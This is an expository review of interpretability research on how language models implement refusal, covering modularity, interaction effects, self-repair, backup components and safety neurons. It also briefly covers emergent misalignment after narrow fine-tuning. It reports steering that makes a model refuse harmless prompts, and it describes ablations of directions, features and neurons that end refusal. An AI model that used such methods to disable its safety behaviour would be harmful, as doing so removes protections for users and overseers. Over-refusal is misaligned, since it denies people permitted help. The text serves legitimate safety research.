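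*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers an alternative to the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different personas apart instead of only shifting the assistant towards a harmful one. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning on harmful data while also training the model to keep its original questionnaire answers under different personas. If the assistant still became misaligned, a collapse of the personas would not be necessary for the misalignment.

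Orgad and colleagues had more success separating general misalignment from the narrow training. When they removed a small set of weights before fine-tuning, the models still learned the bad advice but became less misaligned on other subjects. Removing the weights they had linked to harmful answers did not have this effect, so models seem to depend on different weights for writing a harmful answer on request and for volunteering one after narrow training.

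## What modularity means, and components that share or combine functions

Causal modularity is the condition that one mechanism can change while the others keep working as before. One question about modularity is whether an intervention can remove broad misalignment and leave narrow bad advice in place.

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward proposed a test for whether two mechanisms are distinct: they "should be changeable (in principle) independently of one another" (quoted in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do operator, builds the same idea into his definition of an intervention. Each equation in his models represents an autonomous mechanism, so the do operator can replace one equation without changing the others (*Causation and Manipulability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

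Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write the condition as a formula. If an intervention replaces $f_i$, the mechanism that sets $x_i$, with $\tilde{f}_i$, then

$$p_{do(f_i \to \tilde{f}_i)}(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \tilde{p}(x_i \mid \widetilde{Pa}_i) \prod_{j \neq i} p(x_j \mid Pa_j)$$

Only the factor for $x_i$ changes. Turning on a hose wets the ground, for example, but it doesn't change how rain wets the ground.

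Much of causal reasoning depends on modularity. Lange and Kording point out that do-calculus, Pearl's rules for predicting the effects of interventions from observations, would not exist without it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that it lets researchers separate direct from indirect effects. In the 1970s, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. To isolate the direct effect of sex, a researcher imagines that everyone applies to mathematics, then changes the sex stated on the form. Combining these two interventions gives the right answer only if fixing the department doesn't alter how the university responds to an applicant's sex.

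### Modular equations, overlapping roles

A neural network meets the condition for modularity by construction. When a researcher overwrites one attention head's output, every other head and neuron still applies the same function to whatever inputs it now receives. Asking whether a network's refusal component is modular may therefore seem odd.

Whether a model's components count as modular depends on whether they are defined by their location in the computation graph, as in "head 7 in layer 12", or by their role, as in "the refusal component". One head can have several roles, several heads can share one role, and a head's role can depend on what the rest of the model is doing. In all these cases, a researcher can still change only that head's output, but doing so may fail to change refusal or may change other behaviors too.

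The Stanford Encyclopedia entry has a pair of equations that shows how modularity can belong to one description of a system and not to another. With numbers filled in, let $X$ be the harm in a prompt, $Y$ an internal signal and $Z$ a refusal score:

$$Y = 2X, \qquad Z = X + 3Y$$

Substituting for $Y$ gives $Z = 7X$, so the pair $Y = 2X$ and $Z = 7X$ fits every ordinary prompt as well as the original pair does. But if a researcher sets $Y$ to 0 on a prompt where $X$ is 1, the network gives $Z = 1$, while $Z = 7X$ still gives 7. If further training changed the 2 to a 4, the 7 would also have to change, to 13. The equations in the second pair therefore don't describe separate mechanisms.

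### Features that can be set separately

Geiger and colleagues, in their theory of causal abstraction, define separable parts without assuming that these are neurons or directions. They start from two properties of ordinary interventions that fix a variable at a value. Writing $x \circ y$ for setting $X$ to $x$ and then $Y$ to $y$:

- If $X$ and $Y$ are different variables, the order doesn't matter, so $x \circ y = y \circ x$.
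- If they are the same variable, the later setting overrides the earlier one, so $x \circ y = y$.

A family of operations with this structure is called an intervention algebra. One example uses the digits of an integer. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 0 and the units digit to 9 gives 409 in either order, and setting the tens digit again overwrites its earlier value. The digits therefore behave as separate variables, even though the computer may store only one number.

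Setting an activation's size along the refusal direction to a fixed value follows the rules. Adding the refusal vector does not, because a second addition moves the activation twice as far instead of overriding the first. Adding the vector can still show that the direction has an effect, but it doesn't set a variable to a known value.

Removing two directions can also break the rules if they aren't perpendicular, and many of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions aren't. Suppose two directions, $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the activation is $(1, 1)$. Removing $u$ and then $v$ gives $(-0.48, 0.36)$, while removing $v$ and then $u$ gives $(0, -0.12)$. In the first order, removing $v$ changes the activation's value along $u$ from 0 to −0.48. An experimenter who removes several such directions one after another therefore can't assume that the earlier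 ones are still gone.

A change of coordinates solves this problem. The same activation equals $0.25u + 1.25v$, and setting the coefficients to zero in either order gives $(0, 0)$. Geiger and colleagues therefore define modular features as variables that form an intervention algebra after an invertible change of variables, such as the rotation that DAS learns.

These rules govern how settings combine and don't restrict what a feature means. Single neurons satisfy them, including polysemantic neurons, which help represent several concepts. Such a neuron is like a digit that is 0 for a prompt that is neither harmful nor defensive, 1 for harmful, 2 for defensive and 3 for both. A researcher can set that digit independently of every other digit, but changing it from 3 to 0 changes both properties at once.

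### When one head carries both harm and topic

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose one attention head carries information about both the harmfulness and the topic of a request to the end of the prompt. While the model processes "How do I get into a stranger's bank account?", a researcher replaces the head's output with its value from "How do I bake bread?" The model stops refusing and explains how to bake bread. A search for refusal phrases would record that the head is necessary for refusal, but the replacement also changed the topic, so the model was no longer responding to the harmful request.

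Woodward's definition of an intervention, also given in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, excludes such cases because it requires that whatever sets $X$ not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. Giving a patient a pill breaks this rule if the patient recovers because of a placebo effect, which doesn't act through the drug. Replacing the head is a proper intervention on the head's output but not on harmfulness, because it also affects the reply through the topic.

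Sources that differ from the base prompt in only one respect can separate the two signals:

| Source prompt | What differs from the base | Expected reply if the head carries both signals |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I bake bread?" | Harmfulness and topic | An answer about bread |
| "How do I get into my own bank account?" | Harmfulness | An answer about bank accounts |
| "How do I steal bread?" | Topic | A refusal |

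If the head carries only the topic and later layers judge harm from it, the bread prompt would still end the refusal, but the prompt about the user's own account would not. *Refusal mechanisms* separated the two signals in this way with a patch that made Llama-2 refuse to give a pie recipe while still calling it a pie.

Prompt pairs that differ only in harmfulness don't always exist. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that causal diagrams of discrimination treat sex as a trait that comes first and has social consequences, when many of those consequences are part of the social category itself. Changing them changes what the variable means, even if the arithmetic is correct. Harmfulness raises a similar difficulty for some requests. A researcher can make a question about bank accounts harmless by changing whose account it is, but instructions for making a nerve agent have no harmless version on the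 same topic. For those requests, it isn't clear that "the same prompt without the harm" describes any possible prompt.

### When two components work only together

The opposite problem arises when one role depends on several components. Suppose a model refuses only when it detects both a harmful goal, $A$, and a request for practical help, $B$:

$$\text{refusal} = A \times B$$

When both components are at 1, ablating either one removes the whole refusal, as in the earlier margin of $4AB - 2$. Their separate effects add up to 2, although the total refusal was only 1.

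Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the missing term. Let $Y(C)$ be the score on the original prompt after patching the components in $C$ with values from another prompt, and let $\varnothing$ mean no patch. Then

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(A,B) = [Y(\varnothing) - Y(A)] + [Y(\varnothing) - Y(B)] + \text{xINT}(A,B)$$

In the example, this equation becomes $1 = 1 + 1 - 1$. The cross-interaction, xINT, is the change in one component's effect once the other is ablated. It is negative here because ablating $B$ has no further effect once $A$ is ablated. It would be positive if either component could compensate for the loss of the other.

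Larger groups have an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on. If refusal were the product of three components, the separate effects would total 3, the three pairwise interactions would subtract 3, and the triple interaction would add 1 back. A group of $n$ components has $2^n - n - 1$ interactions, or 57 for the six Llama-2 refusal heads, and testing each head alone measures none of them.

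$A$ and $B$ still pass Woodward's test, because a researcher can change either one without altering how the network computes the other. But they combine non-linearly, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the effect of one such cause is defined only relative to the values of the others. For example, the claim that $A$ contributes 1 to refusal is true when $B$ is 1 but false when $B$ is 0.

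Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that a single patch contains an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. When a necessity test and a sufficiency test use the same pair of prompts, their results differ by exactly this amount:

$$\text{effect of removing} = \text{effect of inserting} + \text{INT}$$

In the example, removing $A$ from the harmful run changes refusal by 1, inserting $A$ into the harmless run changes it by 0, and INT is 1. (INT is positive and xINT negative because INT subtracts $A$'s effect with $B$ absent from its effect with $B$ present, and xINT does the reverse.)

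The size of INT depends on how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves everything that bypasses it, and how sharply the output score curves between the four runs. INT is zero if the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it simply add together.

Whether this last condition holds can depend on the choice of score. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are −4 without either of two heads, and each head adds 3. The log-odds are then −1 with one head and 2 with both, so the heads don't interact on this scale. The corresponding probabilities are 1.8%, 26.9% and 88.1%. Ablating one head now removes 61.2 percentage points, so the two separate effects total 122.4, but ablating both removes only 86.3. This interaction of −36.1 points comes entirely from the switch to probabilities.

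### How large the interactions are

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared removing and inserting for every attention head in several models. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two tests ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, the correlation was 0.919 when the other prompt swapped the names. It fell to 0.509 when the other prompt used names that didn't repeat, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

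Closely matched prompts therefore reduce interactions, but they can also hide components. GPT-2 small has heads that detect a repeated name and pass on where it occurred. Inserting their output into a prompt with no repeated name does almost nothing, because the later heads that use this output have nothing to apply it to. Removing their output from the original prompt has a clear effect, and nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by that test. With swapped names, the prompts were so similar that four of the nine dropped out of the top 26. These heads behave much like $A$ in the product. All 36 pairings of one of these heads with a later head that depends on them have a negative cross-interaction.

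Interactions between whole groups can be even larger. Ablating the 26 heads in the published circuit for this task lowered the model's score by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone did, which implies a cross-interaction of about −2.5. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

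Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, whose correct circuits they know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that assumes the effects of components add up could therefore pass on most of these programs and still fail on a trained model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't test refusal, but their equation also applies to the head swaps in *From Detection to Refusal*. In all five models where both swaps worked, inserting the harmful signal affected the refusal heads more than removing it did, so the interaction was negative. The detection heads matter less when the rest of the model is also processing a harmful prompt, probably because other components then supply some of the same information. Reporting only one of the two effects would therefore misstate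 the detection heads' contribution.

### The cost of strengthening a refusal feature

If a component for refusal also serves other abilities, strengthening it should affect those abilities too. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They recorded which learned features were active while the model refused a single request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They then fixed candidates at a high value and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals of 250 varied prompts.

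The table compares two strengths of this feature with a written instruction to consider safety. The refusal rates are for prompts from WildGuard, and the last two rows give accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| | No change | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Refused harmless prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
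| General knowledge | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the test questions, so refusals don't explain its lower score. Accuracy fell in every category of the general knowledge test, including mathematics. A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B raised the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered its general knowledge score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

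O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the features lack modularity and that refusal may be entangled with general ability. As a control, they strengthened a feature for Western philosophy. The model then brought up philosophy in unrelated answers and claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and its accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature. They therefore attribute the accuracy losses to feature steering in general.

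The written instruction supports this reading because it made the model refuse more often with almost no loss of accuracy, though it increased refusals much less than steering did. Experiments that remove refusal also support it. If mathematics relied on the same component, removing that component should hurt mathematics, but removing the refusal direction barely affected mathematics in the largest models that Arditi and colleagues tested. That evidence comes from other models and a different kind of component. Yamaguchi and colleagues found larger losses in reasoning models, so some sharing remains possible there. In Phi-3 Mini, though, most of the damage could come from holding any feature at an unusually high value on every token.

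Goel and colleagues' refusal direction is better evidence of sharing, because it affects the model's responses to both harmful requests and disclosures of suicidal thoughts. The last-layer attention step in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* is also better evidence, because it both suppresses refusal and helps the model write ordinary text.

### Would other variables restore modularity?

A component may seem to mix functions only because the researcher chose a poor variable. In the example of the two overlapping directions, the order of removal stopped mattering once the researcher used suitable coordinates. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder with finer-grained features might steer more precisely. Siu and colleagues avoided most of the loss in general knowledge by removing a refusal direction only from selected parts and coordinates of Phi-4-mini, which shows that the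 target of an intervention can matter a great deal.

The right variables may not correspond to any single component. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the hierarchical equality task, which compares two pairs of objects. One node records whether the first pair matches. Another computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No node records whether the second pair matches, and changing the node for the first pair does not affect the output.

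The circuit still has a modular description. The second pair matches exactly when the two nodes agree, so a researcher can combine them into a new variable for the second pair. To make the first pair "match", the researcher fixes the first node at "match" and replaces the other node's function with one that checks only the second pair. In the new variables, these two edits count as one change that does not affect the second pair's variable.

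This flexibility makes the reply hard to refute. As Sutter and colleagues proved, a researcher who may use any invertible change of variables can fit almost any algorithm to a network. Finding variables that obey the rules of an intervention algebra is therefore weak evidence by itself. A claim to have restored modularity for refusal should also pass some tests that could fail:

- **Separate changes.** Setting the harm variable to the value it takes on a harmless prompt should end the refusal while the reply stays on the original topic, and scores on unrelated tasks should hold.
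- **Joint changes.** Setting two variables together should give the output that the high-level model predicts. If that model is $A \times B$, the interaction of −1 is part of the prediction and doesn't count against it.
- **New prompts.** The variables should also work on kinds of harm that played no part in finding them.
- **Further training.** Geiger, Harding and Icard want good explanations to help predict how a system will behave after more learning. If harm and refusal are separate mechanisms, fine-tuning that changes only when the model declines should leave its judgement of harm as it was.

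Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task meets part of the first requirement, because the harmfulness and refusal directions changed the model's answers in different ways. But each run changed only one direction, so the task doesn't show how the two combine.

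## Backups, counterweights and causes the test misses

Suppose a model refuses when either of two components detects harm:

$$\text{refusal} = \max(A, B)$$

Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of two components is active, and a request for help making a bomb activates both. If a researcher ablates either one alone, the model still refuses, and it stops refusing only when both are ablated. A researcher who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for the whole refusal. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own.

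Unequal components are almost as hard to find. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0.9, ablating $A$ lowers the score by only 0.1 and ablating $B$ doesn't change it. A ranking by effect would therefore put both near the bottom.

### Two problems with counterfactual dependence

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces such misses to the definition of causal dependence that these experiments take from David Lewis. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so under Lewis's definition the breaking depends on neither throw.

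In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. A backup component in a network is like Billy's rock because it has no effect while the main component is working. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the main component and miss the backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, the output would stay the same when the main component was ablated, so ablation would miss both.

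The second problem is that an event doesn't always depend on every earlier event in the chain that led to it. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

A model could have the same structure when it answers "How do I kill a Python process?" Let $A$ be an alarm set off by the word "kill", let $B$ be a check of the context that runs only when the alarm is on, and let refusal be $A - B$:

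| Intervention | $A$ | $B$ | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate $A$, $B$ recomputes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The helpful answer depends on the context check $B$, and $B$ depends on the alarm $A$ that triggers it, but the answer doesn't depend on $A$. A search that keeps only components whose ablation changes the answer would therefore keep $B$ and discard $A$.

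Mueller shows the effect of such omissions in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. An earlier study had mapped how the model continues numbered lists, and its map included a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller reran the search, targeting that feature's activation instead of the model's output. The new search found a chain of features that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. It also found features for a citation format that happened to be common in the data, so tracing every local dependency would soon make the map too large to read.

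If $B$ depends on $A$ and the output depends on $B$, then the output also depends on $A$, provided that every path from $A$ to the output runs through $B$ and changing $A$ can give $B$ any value. Few heads or neurons meet these conditions, because the residual stream carries information around them.

When either of two components is enough to cause a refusal (overdetermination), Mueller recommends testing for sufficiency as well as necessity, because a sufficiency test finds both. More varied prompts also help, since two components that respond alike to bomb requests may respond differently to fraud requests. Ablating components in groups is the most direct remedy, but the number of groups grows quickly. The 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat form 523,776 pairs.

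How often this matters is uncertain. In 2024, Mueller knew of examples of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination. When several components push a model towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them still makes a measurable difference.

### The Hydra effect

The examples of preemption came from studies of self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one. *Interpretability in the Wild* found such backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They used factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

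Ablating an attention layer in a Chinchilla model often caused a later attention layer to raise the logit of the model's preferred answer by more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

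McGrath and colleagues describe the two changes with a toy equation, $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component under test and $u$ is its normal value:

- In erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is always 0.
- In self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x$ has its normal value and $u$ otherwise, so setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output at $u$.

Ablating a component $x$ does not change the output if a later component was already cancelling $x$'s contribution, or if a later component replaces that contribution once $x$ is ablated.

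Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and in general text. They measured it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Ablating the head sometimes improved the model's prediction.

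Part of the self-repair occurs because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing logits. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size makes every other contribution slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally erase some of the head's contribution and erase less once the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

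### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

Tests on an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Let

$$\text{refusal} = A + (1 - A)B$$

with $A$ and $B$ both at 1, and let $N$ be a third component, also at 1, that refusal doesn't use. Ablating $B$ has no effect, and neither does ablating $N$. Both have a gradient of zero, so attribution patching gives both a score of zero. After $A$ is gone, ablating $B$ ends the refusal and ablating $N$ still does nothing.

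Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this can defeat any score that uses only a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Their own method measures each component's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating a known set of main components $S$. If $z_M$ stands for the logits after ablating the set $M$, the score of component $u$ is

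$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in logits. For each prompt, it takes the variance of the change over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its original probability, and then averages over prompts. Researchers therefore don't need to specify a correct answer. A component that matters equally before and after the ablation scores zero, and one that matters more afterwards scores above zero. The change in effect also includes every interaction between the component and the ablated set, so researchers don't need to test the subsets one by one.

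Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Three heads do most of the copying of the right name, and earlier research had identified eight backups. In the intact model, the right name's logit was 2.57 above the wrong one's. Ablating the three main heads reduced this margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

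They then checked how well different scores ranked the eight backups above the other 133 heads:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact model (a version of AtP\*) | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the main heads | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how the effect is estimated, because the same comparison using AtP\* reached 0.938. The result also depends on which heads are ablated. When Gong and colleagues ablated other groups of three heads at similar depths that caused similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

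An AUC of 0.941 can overstate performance when there are so few backups to find. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.557 (against 0.098 for the version of AtP\*), so the highest-scoring heads still included some that weren't documented backups.

Some of those extra heads may take part in the repair. With the main heads ablated, Gong and colleagues froze the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs so that they couldn't compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups. But when they ablated the top-scoring heads along with the main ones, the margin differed by 0.99 from the margin they got by ablating the documented backups instead. That is not much closer than random heads, which differed by 1.24.

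The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The score correlated positively with how much repair each head carried in eleven of twelve tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit for continuing repeated sequences worked better than adding random heads. None of these tests concerned refusal. To apply the method to refusal, a researcher would first need a set of main components, such as the six Llama-2 heads whose ablation left refusal intact.

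### Repair without a backup

A behaviour can also survive an ablation without any component switching on. Suppose

$$\text{output} = 2A + B, \qquad B = -0.6A$$

At $A = 1$ the output is 1.4. Deleting $A$ lowers the output by 1.4, although $A$ by itself contributed 2. By Rushing and Nanda's measure, the network has repaired 0.6 of the damage, but the difference arises only because $B$ no longer has anything to subtract.

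Now replace $B$ with a true backup that stays at 0 until $A$ falls below 0.25, then jumps to 0.6:

| $A$ | $B$ as counterweight | Output | $B$ as backup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Deleting $A$ lowers the output by 1.4 in both networks, and $B$ rises by 0.6 in both. Halving $A$ distinguishes the two networks, because $B$ rises by 0.3 where it is a counterweight and doesn't change where it is a backup.

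Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like self-repair is usually the first kind. They studied Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models classifying statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core.

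Instead of deleting the core, they changed its activation by a controlled amount. Let $a$ be its activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the core to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the core at its normal value, a dose of −1 gives it the partner statement's value, and a dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two values.

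An ordinary ablation also has a dose on this axis, but the researcher doesn't choose it. If the core's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5. This removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the core beyond its normal value for "false". For a pair with activations of 3.5 and 2.5, the same ablation gives a dose of −6. Two experiments described as deleting a component may therefore have used very different doses.

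Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much each later component supported the right answer at each dose. They did this by giving the component its value from the partner statement, under the corresponding dose, and recording how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. For doses between −1 and 1, they report that a component's contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

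The constant "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the core, and the slope $\gamma$ describes how the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if $\gamma$ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

Of the 81 later directions the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, so not all of them are examples of repair. Lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. A component that switched on at some threshold would have fitted such a line poorly. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

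These results come mostly from one task with a one-word answer, so they don't establish a general law of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions for their effect of promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays could be different elsewhere. The lines hold only within the tested range, and responses level off at stronger doses.

A straight line doesn't rule out a backup either. A component with own = 1 and $\gamma = -1$ contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the core is at its midpoint, as a dormant backup would. Ahmad and colleagues would say its two parts normally cancel. The GPT-2 backups seem to be a mixed case. Their response grew steadily as Gong and colleagues ablated more of the main heads, as the linear law predicts, but their combined direct contribution was positive even before any ablation, so they were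 already helping the model name the right person, though less than they could.

Conditional co-ablation would miss a pure counterweight. In the example above, ablating $B$ changes the output by 0.6 while $A$ is present and has no effect once $A$ is ablated. Because $B$'s effect shrinks, $B$ gets a negative score, even though it accounts for all of the apparent repair. A researcher who wants to explain why a behaviour survived an ablation needs to look for both backups and counterweights.

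### Features that wake up when refusal is suppressed

The self-repair studies above tested facts, names, repeated sequences and general text. The evidence about refusal is less precise and mostly concerns redundancy, not exactly how other components respond to an intervention. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found attention steps that oppose refusal, but these come before the experts that write it, so they can't be counterweights to those experts. They might oppose some earlier signal.

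The most direct evidence of dormant components comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, which searched for sets of learned features that end a refusal when ablated together. It found such sets for about 70% of 861 harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 33% in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, 77 of the selected features were inactive on prompts for which the search had selected them, as were 1,656 in Gemma. Ablating the selected features without these inactive ones ended refusal on only 372 prompts in Llama (43%) and 103 in Gemma (12%), even though setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing.

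The experimenters conclude that ablating the active features causes the silent ones to become active and compensate. When they checked this in Llama, 74% of the silent features became active on template tokens after the ablation.

About 97% of those features became active at the marker that begins the text, which makes it doubtful that they are backup detectors of harm. No later token can affect the first position, so it holds the same values whatever the user asks. A feature that becomes active there must be responding to the ablation, not to the request. It can still affect refusal, because later positions can attend to the first one. Running the same ablation on harmless prompts should activate the same features at that position, and would show whether they relate specifically to refusal.

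The evidence from Gemma is somewhat better. Its silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, and some had descriptions related to harm. Holding them at a high value on the first token made the model call meditation illegal and decline to discuss it. In Llama, the same test produced only garbled text that repeated "no".

### Searching for safety neurons more than once

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for backups by repeating a search in ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In each round, the researchers used probes to shortlist neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and safe ones it answered. They then set each shortlisted neuron to its average on safe requests, and kept it if this lowered the probability of a refusing first token by much more than doing the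 same to control neurons. Before the next round, they fixed all the neurons found so far at their averages on safe requests.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 |

The first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons eventually found in each model. In Gemma, the third round found as many neurons as the second, so a fourth might well have found more.

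Li and colleagues describe the neurons found in later rounds as backups that the dominant neurons had masked. Some may be, but the counts alone don't show it. Each round used new probes and new control neurons, so a neuron that narrowly failed the first test could pass the second without having changed its role. Comparing each neuron's effect before and after the earlier ones were disabled, as in conditional co-ablation, would distinguish backups from neurons that the first test narrowly missed.

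Ablating the neurons from all three rounds together reduced refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points on prompts like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a separate set. In some models this mostly removed stock refusal phrases. On another set of harmful requests, the drop in refusals measured by a judge model was 0.09 to 1.88 times the drop measured by a phrase search. Where the ratio was low, the model often still refused in other words.

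A search for single neurons can also miss a cause spread thinly across many neurons. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with harmful images and a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. They found at most nine neurons in any model. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of these inputs, as measured by phrase search, but none of its neurons passed the test.

They infer that refusal of harmful images relies on at least 50 directions, while refusal of harmful text needs about five. But a single direction spread across many neurons could explain most of their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a neuron-by-neuron search would probably miss it. Removing the one direction that best separated harmful from safe images cut refusals by 30 points, while removing a random direction cut them by 5. Removing 50 directions cut refusals by 53 points, but removing 50 random ones cut them by 25.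 The advantage over random directions therefore grew only from 25 points to 28.

Components that appear critical in one test may be dispensable in another. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed 30 components labelled safety-critical from a model that had already lost half its weights to compression. The model still gave coherent refusals 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% when random components were removed instead. Backups could have compensated for the missing components, or the 30 components may have been poorly chosen.

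### Different neurons, the same refusal

Redundancy can also mean that different interventions lead to the same result. To make models refuse more, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, looked for rows of weight matrices that push a model towards complying with harmful requests, and zeroed them. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. Two attribution methods ranked the rows, and of all the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both.

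The two methods chose very different rows, but zeroing either set made the models refuse more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of requests about hate and crime rose from less than 50% to between 82% and 95%. The choice of rows still mattered. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer, as a control for one of the methods, the model refused only about 27% of these requests.

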